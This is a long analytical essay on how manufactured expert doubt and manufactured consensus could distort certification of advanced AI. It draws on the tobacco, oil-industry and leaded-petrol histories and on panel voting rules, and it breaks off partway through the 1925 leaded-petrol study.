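# Manufactured doubt and manufactured consensus as threats to AI safety certification

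## Certification, expert disagreement and who gains from each error

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of AI that would far outperform people at nearly every mental task. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, a pioneer of the field, among the signatories, alongside the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon. According to the institute's own account of the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the signatories would keep the prohibition until there is both firm public "buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The Statement does not specify who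 would measure that consensus or how, which disciplines would qualify, how large a share of scientists would make it broad, or whether people paid by AI companies would count.

Petitions usually leave out such details. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, defends the sentence as a public signal of shared concern, with policy to follow. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told critics who wanted more detail that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone defined "child" or "labour". A statute would need to be more specific. Regulators already certify aircraft and license medicines on expert advice, and if a legislature made the Statement's sentence into law, someone would have to certify AI in the same way. Everyone with money or standing at stake would then have a reason to try to influence the count of experts,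 as tobacco companies once did with the science of smoking.

Proposals to fill the gap differ on who should decide. In a debate transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark wants AI companies to satisfy independent experts who have no financial stake. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to put the prohibition into practice and gave control of it to an executive council that starts with two members, the United States and China. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of AI safety experts whose approval would relax the limits, and warns that governments may not share the council's view of the risk.

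### A panel of nine

Suppose a government appoints nine scientists to decide whether a company may release a new AI system. Their decision is a safety verdict, a formal finding by an authorized body that an AI system or method is or is not safe enough to proceed. The roster is the list of experts entitled to sit or vote. The government wants wider agreement than a simple majority of five, so it requires six votes for a finding either way. A required share above one half, here two thirds, is a supermajority. The government could also adopt a veto rule, which would let one member, perhaps the specialist in biological weapons, block approval whatever the other eight think.

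The panel can make two kinds of error: a false approval, where it rules that something dangerous is safe, and a false refusal, where it rules that something safe enough is unsafe or reaches no verdict on it.

If the panel reaches no verdict, the outcome depends on the default, which either lets the system go ahead or makes it wait. A system that is safe enough passes when six of the nine members see that it is. If one of those six changes their mind or is replaced by someone who disagrees, the vote becomes five to four, too few for a finding either way. When the default is to wait, that one seat has produced a false refusal. Changing one seat can also prevent a verdict when the system is dangerous and six members see the danger. If the default is to go ahead, the company then releases a dangerous system that the panel never found safe. This is not strictly a false approval, since the panel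 approved nothing, but the harm is the same, and the company only had to prevent a supermajority, which is easier than winning one.

Someone who wants to influence a certification decision can do it by capture, which means gaining control over the judgement of a panel member, a panel or a regulator that ought to be judging them. They can also change what the panel sees of the wider field. Manufactured doubt is apparent expert disagreement that an interested party has created or enlarged by funding, selecting or publicising evidence and people. Manufactured consensus, which some philosophers call manufactured certainty, is apparent expert agreement that an interested party has created by the same means or by excluding dissenters.

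### Who gains from doubt, and who from agreement

Whether a company would pay for manufactured doubt or manufactured consensus depends mostly on whether its product is allowed by default. *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983) describes two kinds of regulation in the United States. Under "standard setting", a firm operates freely until an agency shows a hazard and orders a change. Under "screening", the firm must first persuade the agency that its product is acceptable. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, sets standards, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) screens.

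OSHA had begun to require employers to prove that exposure to certain chemicals was safe, but in the 1980 benzene case the Supreme Court in effect told the agency to go back to showing a "significant risk" itself. The FDA, by contrast, can reject a new food additive because it doesn't know whether the additive is safe. Huber points out that screening lets in only what is acceptably safe, while standard setting keeps out only what is unacceptably hazardous, and that the gap between them is often wide. Uncertainty about a product in that gap counts against whichever side has the burden of proof.

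| Default | The seller gains from | Those who want the product stopped gain from |
|---|---|---|
| The seller may sell until someone shows harm (standard setting) | Doubt about the harm | Agreement that the product is harmful |
| The seller may sell only after showing safety (screening) | Agreement that the product is safe | Doubt about the safety |

The table shows what is enough for each side, which may be less than it wants. A seller in the upper row would prefer general agreement that the product is safe, but doubt is probably easier to create, because a few credible dissenters can supply it, while agreement takes most of a field. Whether delay helps the firm also depends on the type of regulation. Huber notes that under standard setting, delay postpones the cost of compliance, perhaps forever if the firm has a good lawyer. Under screening, the firm pays for the delay, while its research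 costs go unrecovered and its patents run down.

Neither row is neutral. Huber disliked screening and thought it kept out new products that were safer than the old ones. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects the strongest form of the principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk. He argues that inaction creates risks too. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008), a philosophical paper, distinguishes law and formal debate, where one side can win by default when the other fails to prove its case, from discussion that aims at truth, where everyone who makes a claim owes reasons for it. The Statement would tie the two together by making a legal prohibition depend on the state of a scientific discussion, which would give some people a financial reason to influence that discussion.

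AI today sits mostly in the upper row. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models. It finds that lawmakers are now converging on a lighter requirement, that developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. Publishing a framework does not by itself make a developer wait for anyone's approval.

Several proposals would move AI to the lower row. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar in the US Congress, would pause advanced AI until a new agency, advised by a board of experts, has rules and review processes. Developers would then need final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours safety cases, in which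 a developer makes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), the reasoning behind such schemes is that providers know more about their models than regulators do, so they should carry the risk of demonstrating compliance.

If any of this becomes law, AI developers would need experts to agree, whereas tobacco companies benefited from doubt. A regulator who had learned from tobacco to watch for paid doubt would therefore be watching for the wrong kind of influence.

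Even an outright ban would need experts to decide which systems it covers. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence with no condition for lifting the ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) describes a British bill, opposed by the government, to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's definition includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, while the Statement's preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system could easily meet the first description but not the second. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who debated Tegmark, expects any legal definition to cover technologies that people would want.

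### Who might want each error

Most people want a particular outcome, not an error for its own sake, and they accept the risk that the verdict behind that outcome is wrong.

Developers have the clearest interest in approval, since a finished model earns nothing until it is approved, and their investors share that interest. Both also have an interest in securing public buy-in, the Statement's other condition. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, recalls hearing there that the company needed to sell the public on artificial general intelligence, or people would get angry and not let the company build it. This is one person's recollection, quoted by thezvi, but it suggests that public buy-in is as open to manufacture as scientific consensus.

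Governments in competition lean towards approving their own country's systems. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," President Trump said in September 2026, according to Roll Call. A government that believes this also has reason to want its rival's systems refused, which creates a conflict of interest in a treaty that puts the two leading rivals in charge.

The interests of rival companies are harder to infer. A company that has fallen behind gains if the panel delays the leader, while a leading company may welcome expensive certification because it keeps smaller firms out. In Huber's example, a pesticide that needs $20 million of tests but would earn its maker only $19 million will never be submitted to an agency, even if it is perfectly safe. OpenAI's past support for licensing is therefore consistent with both a sincere wish for safety and a wish for fewer competitors, and an observer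 cannot tell from the support alone which motive was behind it.

Campaigners may prefer a false refusal to any risk of a false approval. Finke expects pressure from both directions on any condition for ending an AI limit. Companies would try to meet the condition whether or not the danger had passed, and others might spend money to keep the limit after AI had become safe. If the condition were an absence of accidents, Finke adds, people who wanted to keep the limit could cause accidents on purpose.

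Campaigners also have some influence over the question experts are asked. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats the Statement's two conditions but asks for consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely", where the Statement has "will be done". That one word might decide the verdict, because experts could agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that the companies would use it.

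Safety researchers and the people who test models for hazards also depend on the danger for funding, and they could lose grants and jobs if the problem were found to be solved. This gives them a reason to oppose certification, but evaluators paid by the developer also have a reason to keep their client happy. Regulators have an interest in avoiding blame. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA puts far too much weight on errors of commission, such as approving a harmful drug, compared with errors of omission, such as withholding a good one. Huber gives a political reason for the same imbalance, which is that consumers don't know what they have lost when a product never reaches them.

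### Telling manufactured opinion from honest disagreement

Experts disagree about AI even when no one is manufacturing doubt, so a split panel is not by itself evidence of manipulation. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while most put the chance lower. They also cite Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, who put the probability of catastrophe at 20%. When a debate host pressed Ball for a number, he said 0.01%, but he later wrote that he had made it up on the spot because he did not think the concept was serious. Finke suspects that a survey of American and Chinese experts on the risks and the best remedies would currently produce contradictory answers and no clear majority.

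A usable test is whether an opinion would be as prominent in the debate if the interested party had not funded, chosen or amplified it. The test concerns prominence, not sincerity, because much manufactured doubt and consensus requires no insincere experts. In biased production, a party runs its own studies and publishes only the favourable ones. In selective sharing, it publicises only those genuine, independent results that favour its side. Industrial selection is subtler because the party funds honest scientists whose methods already tend to give favourable results, which increases their share of the field. They may all believe what they say, but the panel still sees a different balance of opinion than it would have without the funding.

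Suppose a rival of the company had paid for the research posts of two of the three doubters on the panel of nine. If both would have reached the roster anyway, with the same views, their doubt is genuine, even if it benefits the rival. If they reached the roster because of those posts, the rival has manufactured part of the panel's disagreement, even though both believe what they have said.

The test gives a mixed result for the Statement. Hinton and Bengio were well-known critics before the institute collected their signatures, so their opinions would be about the same without the Statement. The appearance of a united field is less secure. Shortly after the launch, thezvi noted 32,214 signatories, and Tegmark summarized their position in the press release as "experts want to ban it". But a petition records only the people who agree, many of these signatories were not scientists, and the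 list doesn't show what share of the relevant experts signed.

A claim can be true even when the person making it stands to gain. A company's own study may be correct, and a campaigner who lives on donations may be right about the danger. Manufactured doubt and manufactured consensus do harm by distorting how many experts appear to be on each side. People who cannot check every argument use that number as a rough guide to the evidence, and it becomes less reliable when an interested party has influenced it.

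Tegmark's remedy, a panel of people with no stake, could exclude much of the relevant expertise. Ball replied that nobody can prove a negative, and that researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligent system to find out whether it is safe. If he is right, many of the people who know most about the system will have a stake in it because they helped build it.

Nobody can rerun a debate without the money in it, so any judgment about whether money changed the debate rests on indirect evidence. Company archives can show what a party intended. Statistics can show that funding and conclusions are correlated, but not that one caused the other. Trials and models can show causation, but only under the conditions their designers set.

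## Company archives: how tobacco and oil firms paid for doubt

Lawsuits in the 1990s forced American cigarette companies to hand over their internal files, so historians can trace how doubt was manufactured more closely for tobacco than for almost any other industry. According to Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, Merrell Williams stole other documents while working for a law firm that served the manufacturer Brown & Williamson, and these reached Congress and then the internet. Cigarettes could be sold without any agency's approval, so the companies faced at most what Huber calls standard setting. A seller in that position only has to keep the harm unproven.

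### A truce at the Plaza Hotel

In December 1952, *Reader's Digest*, then the most widely circulated publication in the world, published "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, doctors at Sloan-Kettering Memorial Hospital showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes a media frenzy and a panicked tobacco industry.

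The heads of the largest tobacco manufacturers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* gives the date as 14 December. The Department of Justice's *Proof Brief for the United States of America* describes much of what followed. Government lawyers wrote it to defend a later court victory over the companies, so it is one side's account, but it cites the trial judge's findings and the original documents point by point.

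The companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Its head, John W. Hill, persuaded the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to the review *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The firm also wanted the manufacturers to all agree not to claim that filters, toasting or cigarette length made a brand less likely to cause "you-know-what", as a planning memo put it. A company that advertised a safer cigarette would have conceded that the others were dangerous, and competition might then have put pressure on the industry that would otherwise have had to come from regulators.

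On 4 January 1954 the companies published the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, with an estimated 43 million readers. The text is milder than its reputation. It cites "distinguished authorities" as saying that lung cancer has many possible causes, that the authorities disagree on which is to blame, and that nobody has proved it is smoking. The sponsors say they believe their products "are not injurious to health", and promise to pay for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity", with a board of disinterested advisers.

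Some of this was true, since the authorities did disagree in 1954. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the ruling against the companies, Kessler (2006) found that scientists had reached no consensus on smoking and disease before 1964. But readers had no hint that the sponsors had already documented a number of known carcinogens in cigarette smoke, or that they meant to keep the question open whatever the research found.

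### A research committee with a public relations office upstairs

They chose C. C. Little, a prominent geneticist, and named the new body the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from the Empire State Building, one floor below the firm's own offices, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

In 1954 the committee produced a booklet, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*, which collected favourable research and questioned the rest. It went to 176,800 doctors, and another 15,000 copies went to editors, reporters, columnists and members of Congress. These figures come from *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's history of such campaigns, as quoted in the notes to *The Parrot and the Igloo*. Weatherall and colleagues treat the booklet as a typical case of selective sharing, because the committee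 did not need to invent or pay for the research it publicized.

Other statements were plainly misleading. In 1956 scientists at R. J. Reynolds isolated benzpyrene from cigarette smoke and called it "highly carcinogenic". The following year the committee said in a press release that scientists had not isolated it.

The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, paid for a good deal of research. By 1968 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying and publicity arm, could advertise more than 300 independent health studies. But the companies' lawyers also directed a set of "special projects", separate from the ordinary grants, which the judge found were designed to yield favourable results. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used leaked Brown & Williamson papers to examine how lawyers helped choose projects. According to a 1970 Philip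 Morris memo quoted by the Department of Justice, the company wanted evidence against the "allegation" that smoking causes disease.

Some of the tobacco money went to excellent scientists who were not studying smoking. Oreskes and Conway describe a Reynolds programme, worth $45 million from 1979 to 1985, that the physicist Frederick Seitz helped direct. It supported basic research on degenerative disease, including some by Stanley Prusiner, who later won a Nobel Prize. The company did not need to bias Prusiner's results to benefit from funding him and others. It gained a reputation for supporting serious medicine, other explanations for illness, and contact with scientists who might make good witnesses.

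Research on secondhand smoke is the clearest example of biased production. In 1970 Philip Morris acquired a laboratory in Germany, where its chief executive expected fewer "unattractive repercussions" than in the United States. The laboratory found that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette was more toxic to rats than the smoke a smoker inhales. A 1994 status report listed 106 studies. Philip Morris had allowed four of them to be published, the few that suited the industry.

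### "Doubt is our product"

The most quoted document in the archive is a 1969 proposal at Brown & Williamson to print arguments about health alongside the company's cigarette advertisements. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the author was probably Robert A. Pittman, the brand marketing supervisor. "Doubt is our product," the author wrote, because it was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The Department of Justice dates the line to 1967. The company drafted and tested advertisements of this kind for its Kool brand.

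The rest of the file makes it less clear that the line is a confession, which is how people usually quote it. The proposal goes on to express the hope that a public controversy would create an opening for "the real facts about smoking and health". An adjacent list of objectives calls the link with cancer a "false conviction" and the case against cigarettes the greatest libel in the history of free enterprise. The marketers may have written this cynically or believed it, but their method was the same in either case.

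Fred Panzer, a public relations man at the Tobacco Institute, described the strategy plainly in a memo of May 1972. In a passage SourceWatch reproduces, he wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had relied on a "holding strategy" that included encouraging scientific research and "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute*, Panzer thought the industry now had to change its methods and messages to keep the controversy alive.

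In 1999 the federal government sued the tobacco companies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law written to fight organized crime. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury for nine months, and in August 2006 she issued a 1,652-page ruling with 4,088 findings of fact. She found that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than fifty years, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, and that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents. She did not find proof of the government's allegation that they had deliberately chosen not to market less hazardous cigarettes.

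The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding of fraud in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009). Kessler had ordered the companies to publish corrections, and the first appeared in November 2017 (*Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*), after years of further litigation and almost 64 years after the Frank Statement.

### Oil companies and the climate

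The climate files are smaller than the tobacco files, and they came out through leaks, journalism and public archives as well as lawsuits. Oil, coal, car and other companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose mandatory cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. In the early 1990s it told politicians and journalists that the role of greenhouse gases in climate change was "not well understood". But in a 1995 primer for members, its own technical advisers wrote that the basic science of the greenhouse effect, and the potential impact of human emissions, was "well established and cannot be denied". They also examined the main contrarian theories and found them unconvincing, but the coalition cut that section before circulating the primer. The draft surfaced in a lawsuit that car makers had brought over California's emission limits, and Andrew Revkin reported it in the *New York Times*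 in 2009.

In April 1998, a few months after governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on emissions, the same newspaper published details of a leaked plan. Oil company staff, trade association officials and think-tank members had drafted it at the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body. They proposed to recruit and train five independent scientists who had taken little part in the public debate, and to spend several million dollars promoting "scientific views consistent with ours".

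The drafters listed their measures of success under the heading "Victory Will Be Achieved When". Average citizens would recognize uncertainties in climate science, news coverage would show "balance", and supporters of Kyoto would appear out of touch with reality. None of these measures required anyone to believe that the climate was safe. Industry officials said at the time that nobody had formally approved the plan, so it is better evidence of what the drafters thought would work than of what the industry did.

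Exxon's advertising was at odds with its own scientists' projections of global warming. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) compares every known projection that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. When warming over time is compared directly, 63% of the projections were accurate. The figure rises to 83% after allowing for the difference between expected and actual carbon dioxide emissions. The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, about the same as those of academic and government scientists. In 2000 the company ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science".

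ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public, and its case is less like tobacco's than campaigners sometimes suggest. Philip Morris kept its rat studies out of the journals, while Exxon's scientists published much of their work, and some of the projections in the study came from other people's models. Outsiders could have found the science, but the advertisements were aimed at the far larger number of people who would never look for it.

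### Why the same moves suited both industries

Both campaigns called for more research. This was hard to oppose, since scientists nearly always want more research and the companies were paying for it. In 1972 the Tobacco Institute announced that the industry had committed $40 million to research and that the critical questions were still unanswered, as if the spending proved the matter was open. When a regulator must show harm before acting, companies can keep selling their products while the research continues. A drug company waiting for a licence doesn't benefit from this argument, because telling the FDA that the big questions remain open would undermine its own application.

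Companies can also create doubt by funding research on side questions. A regulator who wants to restrict a product has to show that it causes harm, so every other plausible cause of lung cancer makes it harder to restrict cigarettes, even if the research behind it is sound. Tobacco companies used the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund studies meant to show that secondhand smoke was a minor pollutant among many. In climate science, solar changes have served as a similar alternative explanation. The *New York Times* reported in 2015 that Willie Soon, a researcher at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics who attributes much recent warming to solar changes, had received more than $1.2 million from fossil-fuel interests over about a decade. Soon denied that money had ever motivated the research, which may well be true, since industrial selection works even when scientists are honest.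 Such research would do little to help a seller who had to show that a product was safe, because finding another cause of cancer does not make cigarettes less carcinogenic.

Both industries explicitly aimed for balance. A 1990 tobacco publication was titled *Children & Smoking – The Balanced View*, and the companies later encouraged an expert committee to treat them and the health establishment as two legitimate sides, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013). *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined a sample of climate coverage in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002 and found that just over half the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were warming the planet and the view that natural variation could explain the warming. Reporters' ordinary habits could have produced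 much of this balance without help from oil companies. But an apparent tie left the default in place, which was to keep selling cigarettes and oil.

Attacks on individuals depend less on who bears the burden of proof, because a company seeking a licence can also smear its critics. They still work best when the public case rests on a few studies and the people behind them. In 1981 a study of more than 90,000 nonsmoking Japanese women found more lung cancer among the wives of heavy smokers. The Tobacco Institute announced that a mathematical error had invalidated the result. Its own consultant advised that the study was right and the criticism wrong, but the institute still publicized the criticism to more than 56 million people.

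In climate science, the target was Benjamin Santer, lead author of the chapter in a 1995 United Nations assessment that found a human influence on the climate. The Global Climate Coalition accused him of "scientific cleansing" for revising the chapter after a meeting of governments, although he made the revisions in response to comments from reviewers and officials. Industry doubters were easier to replace than a lead author, so the scientists had more to lose from such a fight.

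*Smoke and Mirrors* (2025), by researchers at the University of Bath, reports that tobacco companies still use some of these methods. It cites academics secretly paid by Philip Morris International, nominally independent bodies that the company funded, and legal threats against critics.

### What the files cannot measure

None of this shows how long the campaigns delayed action. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge this about tobacco, and it is partly why they use computer models. Change might have been slow anyway, because smoking was an ingrained habit, even among doctors and legislators, the companies gave money to politicians, and governments collected large sums in cigarette tax. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* also blames universities, foundations and health organizations that took money for endless research when they could have pressed for action.

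A poll two years after the 1954 booklet found that neither press nor public showed noticeable alarm about the attacks on smoking. The industry was pleased, but without a poll from a country where the booklet had not been distributed, it could not tell whether the booklet was the reason. Cigarette consumption per adult in the United States peaked in 1963 and then began a long, uneven decline, while the Tobacco Institute was most active. The campaign did not stop people from learning that smoking kills. It may have slowed them a great deal, but the archive contains no estimate of the delay.

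The court's more than four thousand findings can stand without an estimate of delay because, as the D.C. Circuit explained, the fraud statutes punish a scheme whether or not it succeeds. The government did not have to show that any particular smoker had believed the advertisements.

It is also hard to tell how much industry campaigns influenced climate policy. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The petroleum institute's plan came nine months later, so it cannot have caused that vote. The coalition's earlier lobbying may have contributed, but energy prices and the fear of losing factories to China would have contributed too.

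The available files are also a biased sample, because companies that lost lawsuits had to open their archives and companies that were never sued did not. Nobody can therefore say how common such campaigns are or how often they fail. Tobacco lawyers and employees also destroyed some of the evidence. The files that survived became public late, and a panel ruling on an AI system could not wait forty years for the developer's memos.

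Tobacco companies changed their story after their internal files became public. For decades they had said that nobody knew whether smoking was harmful. Later they told courts that everyone had always known it was, so a smoker who fell ill had only himself to blame, according to the historian Robert Proctor, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). Each claim suited the burden of proof the companies faced at the time.

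### When dissent does harm

If experts can raise doubts honestly or for hire, a certifying body will want a way to tell which doubts to discount. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, proposed one. They start from inductive risk, the idea that how much evidence a scientist should demand depends partly on what it would cost to be wrong. Call the accepted hypothesis H, for instance that smoking causes lung cancer. Dissent from H damages science, on their account, when four conditions hold together:

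- wrongly rejecting H would probably have severe consequences outside science;
- the dissenting research violates established conventional standards;
- it refuses to tolerate risks to producers and accepts risks to the public in exchange;
- those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

The conditions do not mention motive or funding, so people can apply them without guessing at a critic's motives. In *The Fight Against Doubt*, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann (2018) think that no such list can reliably identify harmful dissent, because honest critics often challenge the standards they would have to meet, and scientists reasonably disagree about which risks matter most. A community that labels dissent as harmful may also frighten off people whose objections it needs. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would focus instead on the reasons people have for trusting scientists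 and on open argument about the values behind a policy.

The condition about standards sounds the most objective, but tobacco is a hard case for it. In the late 1950s R. A. Fisher, perhaps the most important statistician of the century, argued that the link between smoking and lung cancer did not prove causation, because some inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. He was also a paid consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers.

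If the condition is applied carefully, Fisher did not violate established standards, which he had largely written himself. He had taught scientists to assign treatments at random, so that no hidden trait could explain the difference between groups. Nobody had assigned people at random to smoke, so by that standard the epidemiologists were breaking the rules. Rules for inferring causes from observation alone were still taking shape, and Austin Bradford Hill's well-known list of considerations did not appear until 1965. A panel in 1958 would first have had to decide whose standards were the established ones, which was most of what the two sides were arguing about.

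The objection also did some good. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out how much more common a hidden trait would have to be among smokers to explain their higher rate of lung cancer. Suppose smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as nonsmokers, but smoking itself has no effect. If only people with the trait get the disease, the ratio of the two cancer rates equals the ratio of how common the trait is in each group. If some people without the trait also get the disease, the ratio of cancer rates is smaller than the ratio for the trait. So the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, and nobody had found such a trait. Statisticians still use this argument to test whether a hidden factor could explain a result, and Cornfield's group might never have made it without Fisher's objection.

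The condition works much better in the 1981 case. The Tobacco Institute's claim about the Japanese study was wrong, and any competent statistician could show this by checking the arithmetic. But by then the main question about smoking was settled, as well as the standards. A body that has to certify a new technology will usually be in a position closer to that of 1958, before either was settled.

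Much of what Kessler condemned was concealment, and a rule against concealment is easier to apply than a rule against bad dissent. It would have covered the unpublished rat studies and the letters to newspapers that industry consultants drafted without disclosing who was behind them. Fisher could have kept arguing if he had declared his consultancy. The rule would have been harder to apply to the Frank Statement, which named its 14 sponsors and correctly said that experts disagreed. To cover the Statement, the rule would have had to prohibit companies from concealing what their own chemists had already found in the smoke.

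## Historical records: how lead and drug companies built agreement that products were safe

Cigarette makers benefited from doubt about whether smoking was harmful, but a company whose product is off the market, or not yet on it, needs experts to agree that the product is safe. American firms were in that position with leaded petrol in the 1920s and with drugs for irregular heartbeat in the 1980s. Both times they got experts to agree, wrongly, that the products were safe.

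### A fuel withdrawn from sale

In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking. The fuel went on sale in February 1923 as "Ethyl" gasoline, a name that left out the word "lead". The next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to market it.

The concentrated compound killed workers who made it. In late October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and some became violent. Five died within a week. A supervisor said the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard" (Kovarik 2005, *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster*). Men had already died at plants in Dayton, Ohio, and Deepwater, New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and the state of New Jersey banned the fuel.

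General Motors had already paid the Bureau of Mines, a federal agency, to expose animals to exhaust from leaded petrol. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, reports that the contract let the Ethyl Corporation see drafts for "comments, criticism and approval". The bureau published its reassuring results within days of the Bayway deaths, but few leading public health scientists trusted them. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's foremost authority on lead, objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

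On 5 May 1925 the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales. No federal law required it to stop, or to get approval before resuming. But bans were spreading, and the company needed someone with authority to say the fuel could return, which in practice moved it from Huber's standard setting to something close to screening.

### The conference of 20 May 1925

Hugh Cumming, the Surgeon General and head of the Public Health Service, called the interested parties to Washington. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) lists delegates from oil and car companies, universities, health departments and trade unions. Cumming told them the conference was "in no sense a legal hearing". Federal law gave the service no power over shipments of leaded petrol between states, even if the delegates found it harmful. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, pointed out that the government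 would have had full authority if petrol were a food.

Henderson's best-known warning was that conditions would worsen "so gradually", and poisoning come on "so insidiously", that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before anyone in government noticed. Needleman and Gee place these words at the conference, but *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* dates them to a speech a month earlier. At the conference, Henderson argued more specifically that a house painter or typesetter might already carry as much lead as the body could safely store or excrete, so a little more from traffic could make many such people ill.

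Robert Kehoe, a young physician at the University of Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired to investigate its plants, replied on the industry's behalf. He said that distribution would stop "from that moment" if anyone could show "an actual hazard", but that nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinion". M. DeM. Touart, medical director of a New York hospital, argued instead that because the fuel was under suspicion, the company should withhold it until someone had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous.

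*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) treats Kehoe's speech as the founding statement of a rule that protected the industry for four decades. The company gave up very little by making the offer, because slow poisoning takes years to become apparent and the company would be selling fuel in the meantime. Most of the data at the conference also came from the industry or from studies it had paid for, so relying on data alone favoured the industry.

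The conference lasted one day, though the Secretary of the Interior had expected it to take several. Kovarik quotes a newspaper report that the organisers had meant to hear from people with rival anti-knock additives. Industry speakers insisted that no real alternative to lead existed, although General Motors researchers had praised alcohol blends a few years before. Henderson had opened the afternoon by asking to end that evening, because he and his colleagues had come at their own expense and were neglecting their work. The early finish may therefore not have been an industry manoeuvre.

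### What the committee could and could not detect

The delegates asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, pay for their investigation "exclusively out of public funds", and have an answer by 1 January 1926 if possible. The panel was not stacked, and it included two men who had already raised concerns. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's medical school, had told the conference that a hazard was "perfectly clearly shown", and Reid Hunt, also of Harvard, had privately warned General Motors before the controversy broke. The other five came from Johns Hopkins, Yale, Chicago, Vanderbilt and Minnesota's board of health.

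James Leake, a surgeon with the U.S. Public Health Service, ran the study in Dayton and Cincinnati, where leaded gasoline had been on sale longest and some firms still used it. His team examined 252 men in October and November 1925, according to the Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926).

| Men | Work | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Drivers for the city of Dayton | Ordinary petrol | Small amounts of lead in faeces |
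| 77 | Drivers for a Dayton utility | Leaded petrol | Practically the same as the city drivers |
| 21 | Garage and filling-station workers | Ordinary petrol | Slightly more lead than the drivers |
| 57 | Garage and filling-station workers | Leaded petrol | More lead again, but no detectable poisoning |
| 61 | Workers in two factories | Heavy lead dust | Far more lead, and clear symptoms |

The study was careful. One doctor took each man's job history and gave him a random number, and the other examiners and the laboratory staff saw only the number. The factory workers were included to check that the tests could detect lead poisoning.

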